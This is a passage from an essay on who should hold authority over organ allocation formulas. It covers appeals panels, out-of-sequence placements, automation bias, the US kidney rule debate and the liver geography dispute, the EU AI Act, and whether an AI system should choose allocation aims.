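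A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay makes the usual reply that the UK's previous liver score was also a statistical rule, and that some rule is inevitable when organs are scarce. A lottery is also a rule, and a doctor's unwritten habits may hide a bias. This is a good argument against abolishing scores without naming a replacement, and Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But any of these rules could allow appeals, so the argument doesn't justify refusing them. Appeals would also take less work here than in many of the systems Wang and colleagues criticize, because a liver score ranks hundreds of people in the UK, while the Dutch welfare scandal they cite involved 30,000 wrongly accused parents.

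### What hospitals do with the power to refuse

US hospitals accepted only 32% of hearts and 37% of livers for the patient ranked first, according to the studies in *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*. Many refusals are sensible, since the organ may be too large or the patient may have a fever. But for every 10% increase in a heart program's acceptance rate, deaths among its waiting patients were 27% lower, with no loss in five-year survival after surgery. Programs that accept more hearts may also be better in other ways, so refusals may not explain the whole difference.

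*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) simulates a system in which hospitals cannot refuse a heart, and finds a drastic improvement in outcomes. But a simulation includes only what is in the records, so if a surgeon refused a heart for a good reason that nobody entered, the refusal looks like a mistake.

Refusals also differ by race. *Lost in Transplantation* (Adam, Bermea and colleagues, 2025) examines offers of hearts, livers and lungs in the US registry. Hospitals had significantly lower odds of accepting a liver or lung for a Black candidate. For all three organs, hospitals were more likely to accept when the donor and candidate were of the same race, and candidates whose hospital rejected an offer survived less time.

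Bias is one possible explanation. Another is that some Black patients are harder to match for clinical reasons. Adam and colleagues found that MELD and the older lung score did not take those reasons into account. An association isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Under either one, a fairer ranking alone would not close the gap.

### Organs that leave the list

Procurement organizations, unlike surgeons, can abandon the offering sequence. In an "open offer", staff choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that 15-year-old Marcus Edsall-Parr ranked first for a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places further down the list. Staff skipped patients in nearly 20% of US transplants from deceased donors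 in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier.

Procurement organizations say they place organs out of sequence to save those that would otherwise deteriorate while one hospital after another refused them. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Because each pair came from one donor, the donor's age and health could not explain why the two kidneys were placed differently.

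| Recipients | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

Patients and kidneys survived equally well in both groups. The two kidneys differed slightly, since 58% of those placed out of sequence were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to implant. But staff were also leaving the list much sooner. The median position at which they first left it, across all out-of-sequence kidneys, fell from 466 in 2020 to 29 in 2024.

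Allocating kidneys out of sequence doesn't seem to have reduced waste overall. Between 2020 and 2023, out-of-sequence kidneys rose from 2% to 16% of transplants from deceased donors, while the proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8%, according to *Health Equity*, the law firm Hooper Lundy's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Discards might have risen more without the practice, because procurement organizations were recovering organs from older and sicker donors.

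In February 2025 the US health secretary ordered the transplant network to produce plans for clearer rules and better compliance, and OPTN (2025) responded the next month. In August the government opened a public dashboard, which showed an out-of-sequence share of 15.2% for June (Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*). The share had fallen to 9% by early 2026. Permanent rules have come more slowly. GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a federal audit, found in January that the health department still had no detailed plan to fix the weaknesses in allocation. By April a working group had drafted a standard definition of an offer, criteria for placing some kidneys faster and a framework for audits, but parts of the work were on hold (OPTN (2026)).

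A written rule for departing from the list's order could keep the benefit of speed without letting staff choose whom to favor. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes giving older patients nearby priority for older kidneys, so that a quick local placement would follow the list's order.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) offer a more general method in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* They estimate the chance *p* that a hospital will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and count a needless departure from the list as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney on it. The expected loss is therefore 1 − *p* for staying on the list and 0.5*p* for leaving it, and these are equal when *p* is two-thirds. If the whole 99% confidence interval for *p* lies above two-thirds, the kidney stays on the list. If it lies below, staff may leave the list to place the kidney faster. If the interval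 includes two-thirds, the method doesn't determine which to do.

Two simple models working this way settled 93.5% of the test cases. Pollack and colleagues passed the other 6.5% to a more complex model instead of to people, so they didn't test whether people would decide those cases better. The complex model made many mistakes when it handled every case. Of the 5,170 kidneys it flagged for faster placement outside the lowest-quality group, hospitals had accepted 36% within 100 offers.

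### An appeal to join the list, but not to move up it

The UK has had a National Appeals Panel since 2011 for liver patients who do not meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. The patient's hospital submits the case. Each of the other six transplant centers has one vote, and four votes are enough to approve. The panel looks for a more than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year or a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve.

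Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later, compared with about 83% of patients having a standard first transplant. The appeal patients had a median age of 39, which favors them in this comparison. Still, their survival rate shows that the panel was not giving livers to patients with little chance of benefit. It turned down 19 adults, most of whom had cancers with a poor outlook.

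The seven hospitals together submit only fifteen appeals a year, and patients cannot apply for themselves. The hospitals may choose their cases well, or they may leave out some patients whose appeals would have succeeded. The panel can't tell which from its own records.

Approval also does not affect a patient's place in the ranking, so the panel could not help Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old already on the list who found no way to challenge her score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, her own liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the algorithm, and the health service repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She eventually found a web calculator, built by a surgeon and his team, that let her see how the score treated younger patients. Her experience suggests that an explanation need not be elaborate, since patients can learn much of what they would need for an appeal by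 changing one input and seeing how the score changes.

### Oversight on paper

A doctor who signs every decision may still be deferring to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it, or to overlook a problem because the computer has not flagged it. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

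Transplant surgeons do not seem to defer to the ranking, given how often they refuse organs for the first patient. The greater danger is to patients with low scores, because a hospital considers a patient when an offer arrives and these patients receive no offers. Nobody has a reason to question a low score because it doesn't need anyone's approval.

Even when a hospital receives an organ offer, it has little time to decide. *A Simulation-Optimization Framework To Improve The Organ Transplantation Offering System* (2022) describes a US rule from 2018 under which an offer expires after one hour at the first hospital and after 30 minutes at each later one. Half an hour is enough for a surgeon to check a donor's test results, but hardly enough to investigate why a formula underrates a rare disease.

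Requirements to give reasons can also produce uninformative or misleading records. US hospitals must enter a code when they refuse an organ. Among the donor pairs that Yu and colleagues studied, "other" was the largest category of refusals made in 2024 before staff stopped following the list. In some open offers, a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. The procurement organization typically changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no", according to a letter from HRSA (2025). An auditor who relied on that record would conclude that the hospital had refused the organ for the first patient.

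Review after the event also has limits. A committee used to examine every departure from the list, but by 2024 there were too many to examine each one closely.

### Who answers for a death

Suppose a surgeon accepts a liver for the patient at the top of the list, and that patient dies in surgery. The surgeon had the donor's details and could have refused the liver, so should answer for accepting it. Now suppose the operation succeeds, but a patient at another hospital dies waiting because the score understated that patient's risk. The surgeon had no access to that patient's records and no say in the ranking. The agency that chose the formula and kept it in use should answer for this death.

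Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A fair test of responsibility is whether the person had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. By that test, a surgeon with 30 minutes and an unexplained ranking is responsible for judging whether the organ suits the patient, but not for checking the score.

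Often it isn't clear whether the decision caused the death. In 2023 OneLegacy, the procurement organization for Los Angeles, made an open offer of a heart after offering it to only two patients. The hospital it chose gave the heart to the patient ranked 115th. Damon Gault, who ranked eighth, died six weeks later, but his doctors might have refused the heart if it had been offered to him. OneLegacy said that it had less than 12 hours to place the heart and that the hospital was already sending a surgeon for the lungs. That explains why it chose the hospital, but not who, if anyone, had weighed Gault's claim.

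Courts are poorly suited to such cases. Even the falsified records in Göttingen led to no conviction for the deaths of other patients. A routine review would be more practical. The *Times* counted more than 1,200 people over five years who died after procurement staff skipped them near the top of a list. That is about five a week nationally, few enough for an independent reviewer to examine each death and tell the family what happened.

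### A disease missing from the data

Yara, an invented patient, is 28 and has a rare metabolic disease that barely affects the blood tests used to calculate her urgency score. The score puts her risk of dying within three months at 4%. Her doctor has found 12 published cases, and three of those patients died within three months, which suggests a risk of 25% (99% confidence interval about 7% to 61%). Doctors tend to publish their most dramatic cases, so the true figure may be lower. A liver becomes available, and the patient first in line has a predicted risk of 15%.

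Under a **binding score**, the other patient gets the liver. Nobody can exaggerate Yara's illness to raise her priority, and the agency is clearly responsible for the result. But the score gives her the same priority as patients with matching blood results and much milder disease. Her disease is so rare that the agency might need decades to record enough deaths to correct the score.

With an **advisory score**, the outcome depends on where Yara is treated. A specialist who has treated the disease would probably disregard the 4%, while a surgeon who has never heard of it might accept the figure. Neither can compare her with a patient at another hospital.

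An **override with reasons** would let Yara's doctor move her up by citing the 12 cases. Those cases are a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. But the doctor is also Yara's advocate, and nobody speaks for the patient Yara would displace. If every doctor argued as hard, priorities would inflate, as they did with exception points for liver cancer.

An **appeal panel** can hear from specialists with no patient at stake and ask whether the published cases resemble Yara's. A panel is slower, but her disease was known before this liver was available, so her doctor could have appealed when she joined the list. The UK panel's members must reply within 12 hours in the most urgent cases. If she could deteriorate faster than that, her doctor would need a temporary override, which the panel would review afterward.

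The panel is the best of the four for Yara, provided that it rules before a particular organ is available. Her revised priority can then bind everyone when a liver arrives, though the surgeon can still refuse one that is unsafe for her. Pollack and colleagues' method suggests how to find patients like her without relying on a persistent doctor. Yara's interval includes the 15% she has to beat, so the evidence doesn't show who should come first. Software could automatically refer to the panel every patient with too few similar cases in the data.

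The panel might still get Yara's case wrong, since 12 cases are weak evidence for anyone, but it would leave a written decision that the next patient with the disease could cite. The UK panel has repeatedly approved patients with acute intermittent porphyria, another rare metabolic disease. Doctors involved in the scheme have asked whether to add such conditions to the standard criteria, so that future patients would not need to appeal.

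## Authority over the aims: who may write the formula

An appeal panel can decide that a score understates Yara's risk of dying, but only those with authority over the aims can decide that livers should go to the patients who would gain the most years of life instead of those closest to death. That authority includes setting the formula's weights.

Many settings that look technical are decisions about aims. A setting is one of these if two people who agree on every fact and forecast could still disagree about it. They would have no reason to disagree about MELD's coefficient for bilirubin, which depends on how the risk of death rises with bilirubin levels. But they could disagree about whether a benefit score should count five years of survival or a whole lifetime, because that depends on how much the later years matter.

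Weights work the same way. The current US kidney rule gives a patient one point for each year of waiting and 202 points if the patient's antibodies would attack a kidney from almost any donor. John Friedewald, who chaired the committee that wrote the rule, justified the extra points in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013) by noting that in 2010 such patients received about one offer every 11 years, while patients without these antibodies received about 17 a year. These figures are evidence that the patients needed help, but they can't establish that the help should equal 202 years of waiting.

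### Rewriting the kidney rule, 2003 to 2014

Under the old rule, US kidneys from deceased donors went mainly to whoever had waited longest. Some elderly patients received kidneys that would outlast them, while some young patients received kidneys that wore out and later needed another transplant. The transplant network's board ordered a review in 2003, and a year later it asked for a study of ranking patients by lifetime survival benefit. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how patients, doctors and officials argued about the idea for the next decade.

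The leading proposal was life years from transplant (LYFT). *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* (Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues, 2025) dates the measure to 1999. LYFT measures the benefit of a transplant over a whole lifetime, compared with dialysis. It lacks the five-year cap used in the UK's liver score, so it strongly favors the young.

In February 2007 hundreds of people met in Dallas to discuss a proposed formula for allocating kidneys. The statistical registry, which audits the transplant network but doesn't run its software, had projected that people in their twenties would receive 23% of the kidneys instead of 7%, and that the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half, as Robinson recalled in a panel discussion published as *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023).

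Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer who spoke after lunch, was the first speaker that day without a medical degree or a doctorate. He had polycystic kidney disease, which slowly destroys the kidneys, and had stayed off dialysis by looking after himself. He argued that under LYFT, this care would count against him, and later against his daughters, who had inherited the disease.

Supporters of LYFT could answer that Grawe had already had decades with working kidneys, unlike someone whose kidneys fail at 25. Persad adds in *Against Exclusive Survivalism* that early death often reflects injustice, since people with lower incomes die sooner. But LYFT also favored patients with fewer other illnesses, who tended to be wealthier and White, so it could have deepened that injustice. Grawe could also object that he would miss the turn that a permanent rule favoring the young would give everyone,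 because the rule had rewarded waiting when he was young and LYFT would favor younger patients now that he was old.

The committee was still consulting on LYFT in January 2009 but later abandoned it. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) attributes this to complexity, because a patient's rank could change so much from one kidney to the next that hospitals would struggle to keep everyone's tests up to date. Robinson attributes it more to objections like Grawe's.

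A plan released in February 2011 would have offered the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of adults likely to live longest after a transplant. The other kidneys would have been offered first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The committee estimated that more than 1,100 kidneys would go to patients aged 50 or younger instead of to older patients. Lainie Friedman Ross, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told American Medical News (2011) that this was discrimination. Friedewald told KFF Health News that the Justice Department had also objected, so the committee dropped age matching, though no court had ruled on it.

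The version that took effect in December 2014 kept only the matching of the best kidneys with the patients likely to live longest, known as longevity matching. Friedewald showed the board how five versions compared in simulations:

| Version | Life-years gained | Share of kidneys to patients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
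| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

Choosing longevity matching over plain LYFT gave up about 17,400 life-years and raised the share of kidneys going to patients over 50 by 23 percentage points, a loss of roughly 760 life-years per point. The committee ran more than 50 simulations, but its members had to judge for themselves whether that loss was too great.

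Dropping age matching in response to the legal objection removed age as an explicit boundary but left much of its effect in place. It also meant about 6,800 fewer life-years than under the 2011 plan. The formula that picks the top 20% of patients still uses age, along with time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. In Friedewald's figures, 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25 qualified and nobody aged 56 or over did.

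Waiting time still largely determines who gets most other kidneys, but it now runs from the start of dialysis instead of the date of listing. This change helped patients whom doctors had referred late, and the gap in transplant rates between Black and White candidates narrowed. Patients with the most antibodies rose from 1% of recipients to 12%, then fell to 7%. Access worsened for older adults, although the committee had expected no group to lose much. *Deceased donor kidney allocation*, an Australian cost-effectiveness study, ranked a US-style match of the best kidneys with the best candidates last among the options it compared. Matching the worst kidneys with the candidates likely to die soonest ranked first.

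If the committee's forecast was right, patients lost 8,380 life-years for each year the old rule stayed in place during the decade of debate, so agreeing on the final version in 2009 would have gained them about 42,000 by 2014. Robinson found that participants gradually changed one another's minds about what was fair, which a quick vote could not have achieved, but five years still seems a long delay for that benefit.

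Participants in the debate also missed what may have been the largest unfairness in the system. Kidneys went first to patients in the donor's local zone, and a patient's zone affected the chance of a transplant more than any other factor that should have been irrelevant. In a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson said he found hardly any discussion of geography in the thousands of pages he had read.

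### The liver dispute

In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to a less sick patient there. Her lawsuit forced the subject onto the agenda, and within a week the network had removed the zones from lung allocation.

Six liver patients from New York, California and Massachusetts brought a similar case in 2018. That December the network's board voted to share livers across wide circles around the donor's hospital. Hospitals and patients in the South and Midwest sued in turn, which delayed the change until February 2020.

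The old boundaries were hard to defend, since OPTN (2019) conceded that its regions were administrative units not designed to make the best use of organs. But Malena Carollo, a reporter at The Markup, found that a New York hospital trade association had backed the new map by paying for the patients' lawsuit. The association and two of the country's worst-performing procurement organizations had formed the lobbying group that recruited the patients. New York's own procurement organization had nearly lost its federal contract twice for poor work, and wider sharing brought the city's hospitals more livers without any improvement in local donation. Transplants fell by 44% in Alabama and 38% in Kansas.

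The sponsors' motives don't make the patients' argument wrong, since someone dying in New York has as strong a claim as someone dying in Alabama. The evidence of harm is also less clear than it looks. State transplant totals are based on where operations take place, and some patients travel. Surgeons discarded 949 livers in 2021, the most in nearly a decade. Experts blamed longer journeys for part of that, but discards also tend to rise when donations do.

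The stronger complaint concerns people who never reach the waiting list. The states that lost transplants had lower incomes and fewer insured people than those that gained. The new rule treats listed patients more equally across the country, but a person in rural Alabama who dies of liver disease without seeing a specialist has no score to compare. The choice between fairness among listed patients and fairness among everyone who is ill is as large a question as the one Grawe raised in Dallas, and the hospitals with the most to gain helped settle it for livers in court.

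Kidneys lost their zones in March 2021, and UNOS reports a 29% rise in transplant rates over the following two years.

### Five claims to the formula

Medical experts can predict a rule's likely effects. Without them, nobody in Dallas would have known that LYFT would halve the number of kidneys going to people in their fifties. But medical training doesn't teach them how many life-years to give up for a fairer share for older patients, and surgeons work for hospitals that gain or lose depending on the answer. The risk that laypeople will choose badly without expert help is a good reason to have experts draw up the options, as Friedewald's committee did, but not to give them the final choice.

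A public agency can consider every patient in the country and revise the rule as results come in, but it may be slow to admit a mistake. NHS Blood and Transplant put its revised liver score into use after its own working group had noticed the shift toward older patients. An auditor independent of whoever runs the software helps, as the registry's charts did in Dallas, but only if someone has the power to act on the audit.

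Patients' lives depend on the formula, and donors and their families supply the organs. Candidates, recipients, donors and relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the US network's board. Critics usually object that they argue for people like themselves, and that anyone well enough to spend a day at a meeting in Dallas is untypical. But hospitals also argue for their own interests, often less openly. Robinson suggests paying for things like childcare and meals so that more people can attend, as participatory budgeting schemes in Brazil have done.

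The wider public has a claim to help write the formula because people who don't know whether they will one day be a patient of 25, a patient of 60 or a donor have reason to want a rule that is fair to all three. But most of them have never thought about the question, and quick surveys can record unstable or prejudiced answers. A randomly selected panel that heard evidence for several weeks would address much of this problem, though it would cost more and include far fewer people.

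Voters can remove legislators, whose laws bind both agencies and hospitals. But the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 calls only for a computerized system that matches organs to people by "established medical criteria", which leaves the hard choices to others. Legislators can fairly argue that they should set limits, as they have for age and disability, rather than debate how many points each factor should get. Courts can hear a person whom every committee has overlooked, as Holman's case showed, but they are badly placed to write a formula. A judge hears from the parties to one dispute and cannot forecast in a week how a formula would affect everyone else.

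A public body that a legislature can instruct and replace is best placed to make the final decision on the formula, because patients who lose under it can then hold someone to account. Experts would simulate the options, the body would choose among them with patients and donors as voting members, and courts would keep it within the law.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed conditions for this kind of body in the late 1990s. They assumed that fair-minded people would go on disagreeing about rationing, so they asked what would make a decision legitimate even to those who opposed it. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

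- **Publicity:** anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people can accept the reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and the body can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

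The revision of the kidney allocation rules meets these conditions fairly well. The committee published its reasons and forecasts, took comments for 12 weeks in 2012 and changed some details in response. People can also challenge a rule after it is adopted, and OPTN had to answer a formal complaint about a later kidney policy during the Covid-19 pandemic. The liver dispute met the publicity condition less well, because patients in Alabama could read the legal arguments without knowing who was paying for them.

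Critics object that a fair procedure cannot settle what the formula should aim for. Any of the five versions in Friedewald's table could have met all four conditions. The relevance condition excludes reasons such as a patient's wealth, but it admits both life-years and equal chances and provides no way to weigh one against the other. Excluding a reason also requires the kind of moral judgment that the procedure was meant to replace. Ross and the defenders of the 2011 plan disagreed about one such judgment, whether age was a relevant reason.

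Daniels had anticipated part of the criticism. His *Four Unsolved Rationing Problems* (1994) lists the balance between best outcomes and fair chances as a problem that general principles of justice leave open. He also asks when a fair democratic process is the only way to determine a fair result. On that view, a good procedure can't prove that 52% is the right share for patients over 50, but it gives a patient who loses out some reason to accept the result. This defense is reasonable when several answers are tolerable, but it would not excuse an intolerable one, such as a rule that put older patients at the back of every list, even if the rule were public and their appeals were heard courteously.

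Another gap in the four conditions is that none of them determines which questions a body must ask. The kidney committee could have met all four without ever discussing the geographic zones. One safeguard is to publish regularly how much each supposedly irrelevant factor affects a patient's chance of a transplant. An analysis of that kind showed how much the zones mattered.

### The law in late 2026

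The US transplant network still works under the 1984 act and a federal rule from 2000. According to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, the rule requires a balance between efficient use of organs and equitable access. The rule doesn't specify the balance, which left the network to choose among the five kidney versions.

The way the network is run is changing much more than its aims. A single contractor, UNOS, ran it for four decades. A September 2023 law let the government divide the work among several contractors, and by August 2026 the old model was breaking up, according to Mondaq's *The OPO Rule And Your Hospital's Business Model*. Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026) describes new vendors, governance and data systems as part of the rebuilding still under way in October. New contractors may run the matching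 software better, but Carollo pointed out when the government announced the breakup that it does not guarantee anyone will revisit the liver map.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically. The document also lists software that rations home-care hours, but it doesn't mention organ allocation. Triage software that makes clinical assessments will often count as a medical device, which the act covers separately. A fixed formula such as MELD may not count as AI under the act.

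None of the main high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for triage systems would have begun.

| Systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
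| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Once the duties apply, makers will have to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. These human oversight rules protect authority over individual cases but have little effect on authority over aims. The maker of a triage system must record what it is designed to optimize, and regulators can inspect the record, but patients get no vote on whether the system should count lives or life-years.

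### Could an AI system choose the aims?

A more accurate model would improve the kidney table and might replace its figure of 8,380 life-years. It would also end some disputes, because people sometimes oppose a rule on a mistaken belief about its effects. If LYFT had turned out to take only a few kidneys from older patients, Grawe might have had no reason to speak. But even with perfect forecasts, someone would still have to choose among the rules in the table.

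The more serious argument for delegation is that an AI system might set fairer weights than a committee if it reasoned about ethics better. It would also have no personal stake in who gets a kidney, unlike a patient or a hospital employee, and it could read every public comment and notice when a committee contradicted itself. However, its developers would have shaped its reasoning, so somebody would need to check it. An agency can check a survival forecast against later deaths, but it has no comparable record for checking how much weight age should get.

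Having the best answer about kidneys and age doesn't entitle a person or a machine to impose it on the people who would wait longer as a result. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks anyone who claims power because they know more: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking but has no right to force the patient to stop.

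An accountable body could still delegate a limited choice. The US network's board might let a system vary the weight of distance in the lung score between 10% and 15% to waste as few lungs as possible. The board would have to publish each change with the forecast behind it, hear objections and keep the power to switch the system off. Patients who disliked the aim or the limits would know to blame the board, which had chosen both. If the system could decide that wasted lungs mattered less than long journeys, it would be setting the aim without the authority to do so, even if it forecast the effects accurately.
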